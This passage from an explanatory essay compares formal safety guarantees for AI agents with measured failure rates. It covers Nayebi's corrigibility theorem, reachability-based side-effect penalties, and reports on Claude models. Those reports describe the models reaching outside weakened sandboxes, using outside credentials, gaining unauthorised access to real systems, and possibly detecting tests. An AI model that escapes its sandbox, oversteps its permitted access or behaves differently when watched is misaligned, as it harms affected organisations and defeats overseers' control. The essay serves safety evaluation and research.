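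The guarantee is exact within this game, but it comes from requiring the assistant to ask permission for everything. When Nayebi extends the game to many rounds, acting without approval in any round still counts as a failure. A chatbot that proposes one action at a time could work this way, but someone supervising an agent that takes thousands of steps would have to approve each one.

If the assistant must learn its scores from data, the guarantee becomes a limit on probability. For a single round, Nayebi proves that the chance of acting without approval, lying or closing off options grows at most in proportion to the errors in learning and planning. The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem assumes a limit on the largest error across all possible histories. A large error on one history in a million hardly affects the mean, but the agent might disable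 its off switch in that history. Learned value functions for physical systems have the same weakness.

The theorem for many rounds has a condition that makes it much less general than it looks. Future rewards count for less than present ones, by a factor of γ for each round of delay. The theorem requires each of three safety margins to be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times a total that includes the first four weights. One of these margins is always smaller than the fourth weight. Since the weights decrease, the total is more than four times the fourth weight. The condition can therefore hold only if

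8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, which means γ < 1/9.

As stated, the theorem covers only agents that value a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. The problem to be solved was agents resisting shutdown to collect later rewards, and agents that discount the future this heavily have little reason to do that.

### Undecidability and the finite horizon

Nayebi also considers agents that an attacker has altered, whose scores may no longer be the ones the designers chose. No algorithm can decide, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility. The proof follows the one for ordinary programs and uses an agent that runs a program and misbehaves only if that program stops.

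Nayebi lists three ways forward: building only a restricted kind of agent that an algorithm can check, accepting statistical guarantees, and relying on several layers of incentives, detection and response. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to accept the restriction on agents.

However, Nayebi argues that a randomised algorithm can efficiently check whether the agent can violate corrigibility within a fixed number of steps. The developer could also prove the result to an outside auditor without revealing the agent's weights or its users' data.

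As worded, the result is about whether the chance of a violation within the horizon is exactly zero, which seems too strong a standard. Suppose an agent picks random values for the variables in a logical formula and misbehaves only if those values make the formula true. Its risk is exactly zero only if no values make the formula true, and no known method can check this efficiently for every formula. An auditor can efficiently sample runs instead. If a million sampled runs contain no violation, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the risk per run is below three in a million.

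A finite horizon also excludes everything after it. Nayebi means horizons like those of current tests, which cover thousands of tokens. An agent could pass while moving into a state that makes a later violation unavoidable, as the car did under the rule with a one-second horizon.

Nayebi also proves that being corrigible and being beneficial are independent. An assistant can wait for approval every time and still do harm if the person approves harmful actions. To show that the five scores lead to a net benefit, Nayebi has to assume that the person switches the assistant off whenever its action would probably be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown is on average no worse than neutral.

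### Penalties for making states unreachable

The score for leaving options open comes from relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and four colleagues proposed in 2018. A verifier uses reachability to show that a system cannot get to certain bad states. Krakovna and her colleagues instead used it to penalise an agent for making any state harder to reach, without labelling any state as bad.

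Let R(s; x) measure how easily the agent can get from state s to state x, from 0 for "never" to 1 for "at once". Let s be the state after the agent's action, and s′ the state that would have followed if it had done nothing. The penalty is the average, over all states x, of

max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Suppose a robot in a storeroom has to get past a box. The room and the box have ten possible states, and we count a state as 1 if the robot can reach it at all. If the robot pushes the box into a corner, it can't pull the box out, and only four states remain reachable, so the penalty is 6/10 = 0.6. If it takes a slightly longer route and pushes the box along a wall where it can still be moved back, all ten states remain reachable and the penalty is zero.

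The method's main attraction is that the designers did not have to tell the robot that a box in a corner was bad. It can discourage side effects they never thought of, whereas a safety property covers only what its specification mentions. But the penalty also applies to irreversible changes that people want. For example, a robot that permanently repairs a gas leak makes all the states with a leak unreachable, so the designers have to offset the penalty elsewhere in the reward.

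A large enough reward can also outweigh the penalty. If the designers subtract the penalty from the reward at full weight, the robot will push the box into the corner whenever doing so earns more than 0.6 extra reward. The method doesn't rule out any event, so it gives no safety property, although its central concept comes from people who prove such properties.

If the penalty compared the present with the starting state, the robot would be penalized for changes that other people made, and it would gain by preventing them. Comparing the present with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing avoids this, but the robot then needs a model of its environment to predict that outcome.

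Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli generalised the idea in 2020 as attainable utility preservation, which measures how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals. Nayebi adapts it to agents that can't observe the whole state. The designers choose quantities to protect, and the penalty is the average change in the expected values of those quantities. If the two quantities are whether the off switch works and whether the power is on, an action that lowers the chance of a working switch from 100% to 80% and doesn't affect the power has a penalty of 0.1.

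Nayebi gives this score a higher weight than the task, so that success at the task can't make up for an irreversible change. That is closer to a constraint than the penalty Krakovna and her colleagues use. The measurements are less advanced than the theory. According to Nayebi, they work for chats of about 4,000 tokens, and extending them to agents that use tools for hours will need richer data.

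### How often Claude leaves a weakened sandbox

Developers who release a model have to rely mainly on measurements. Many run their agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that the model used credentials or files from outside this sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the overall risk of unsafe behavior in high-stakes settings as low.

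"Mythos 5.2 never uses credentials or files from outside its sandbox" is a safety property in the formal sense, and the model doesn't have it. A single scenario in which the model violated it would have been enough to show this. The newer model violated it about a twelfth as often as the older one (3.1% compared with 39%), but by the formal standard neither model has the property.

Anthropic's rating is instead a judgement of probability and severity. Its *Risk Report* (2026), which was published in August and so covers earlier models, argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that several kinds of catastrophic harm are likely to be mitigated. A few observed violations are compatible with all three claims.

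Such judgements are hard for outsiders to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low, but calls Anthropic's borderline ratings "a function of vibes". Anthropic collects a great deal of data and then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. On biological risk, Mowshowitz asks what higher number would have counted as crossing it. A formal specification must state the threshold before anyone runs the test.

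A rate also depends heavily on which event the testers count. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which a model gets a routine task in a weakened sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in between a fifth and a third of these cases, but went on to behave in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models did. Reaching outside the sandbox and using what is there are different events, which may explain much of the difference between these figures and 3.1%.

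The choice of runs matters just as much. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), it went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were switched off.

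Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts, all from tests in which Claude might have had internet access, found three of them, or one in 47,000. After finding the fourth, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe, which puts the rate at one in 120 million. Both rates are correct, but the second is more than 2,500 times lower because the larger collection includes so many runs in which an incident was unlikely.

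In all four incidents, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. A proof that the tests could harm nobody would probably also have assumed there was no internet access, and failed for the same reason.

### The case for a rate and the case for a guarantee

Developers can already measure a rate, even for models that no verification tool can handle, and they can use it to check whether a change has helped. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tried changes such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a way to report weaknesses. The best result was a 96% reduction in how often the model reached outside the sandbox. At that reduction, a model that had reached outside in a third of cases would do so in about one in 75. Under the standard of "never", the model would fail both before and after, and the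 developers would have no reason to prefer the second version.

Rates can also take account of severity. When an outside tester saw the previous model, Mythos 5.1, exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. The rule "never reads a file outside the sandbox" treats that incident and the theft of a hospital's records as equal violations. A narrower rule could cover only serious harm, but somebody would have to define serious harm, as Dalrymple and colleagues tried to do.

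The argument for a guarantee is strongest when an attacker is looking for exceptions. A measured rate describes only the scenarios tested, and an attacker can choose others. This is why the adaptive attacks on BarrierSteer succeeded far more often than the familiar ones. A proof that covers every input rules out successful attacks within its formal model, but an attacker can still look for a false assumption.

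Small rates also add up. If an agent met 100 independent situations like those in the test of Mythos 5.2, the chance that it would use something from outside the sandbox at least once would be

1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰ ≈ 96%.

Ordinary use presumably contains far fewer such temptations than a test designed to provide them, so this figure can't be treated as a real-world rate. But the number of runs may be enormous. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Fable, which has stronger safeguards against misuse, is available to all users.

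Measured rates are even less informative if the model can detect that it is being tested. The *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that such detection may be more common than Anthropic believes. The requirement that a model behave the same in tests and in use compares executions across the two settings, so a low rate in tests can't establish that the model meets it.

Nobody can measure the rate of the event in Soares's definition, because that would mean letting it happen repeatedly. People who accept a threshold such as 50% have to estimate the chance from less serious failures, theory and judgement. A proof would remove the need for an estimate, but nobody has the environment model it would require.

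Developers can apply the two standards to different parts of a system. "No program inside the sandbox can read a file outside it" is a safety property of ordinary software. It is much closer to what Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved about an operating system than to anything proved about a language model. Engineers can try to prove it whatever the model is like. They can then use the tests in weakened sandboxes to estimate what the model would do if the proof relied on a false assumption, such as that a network connection was off.
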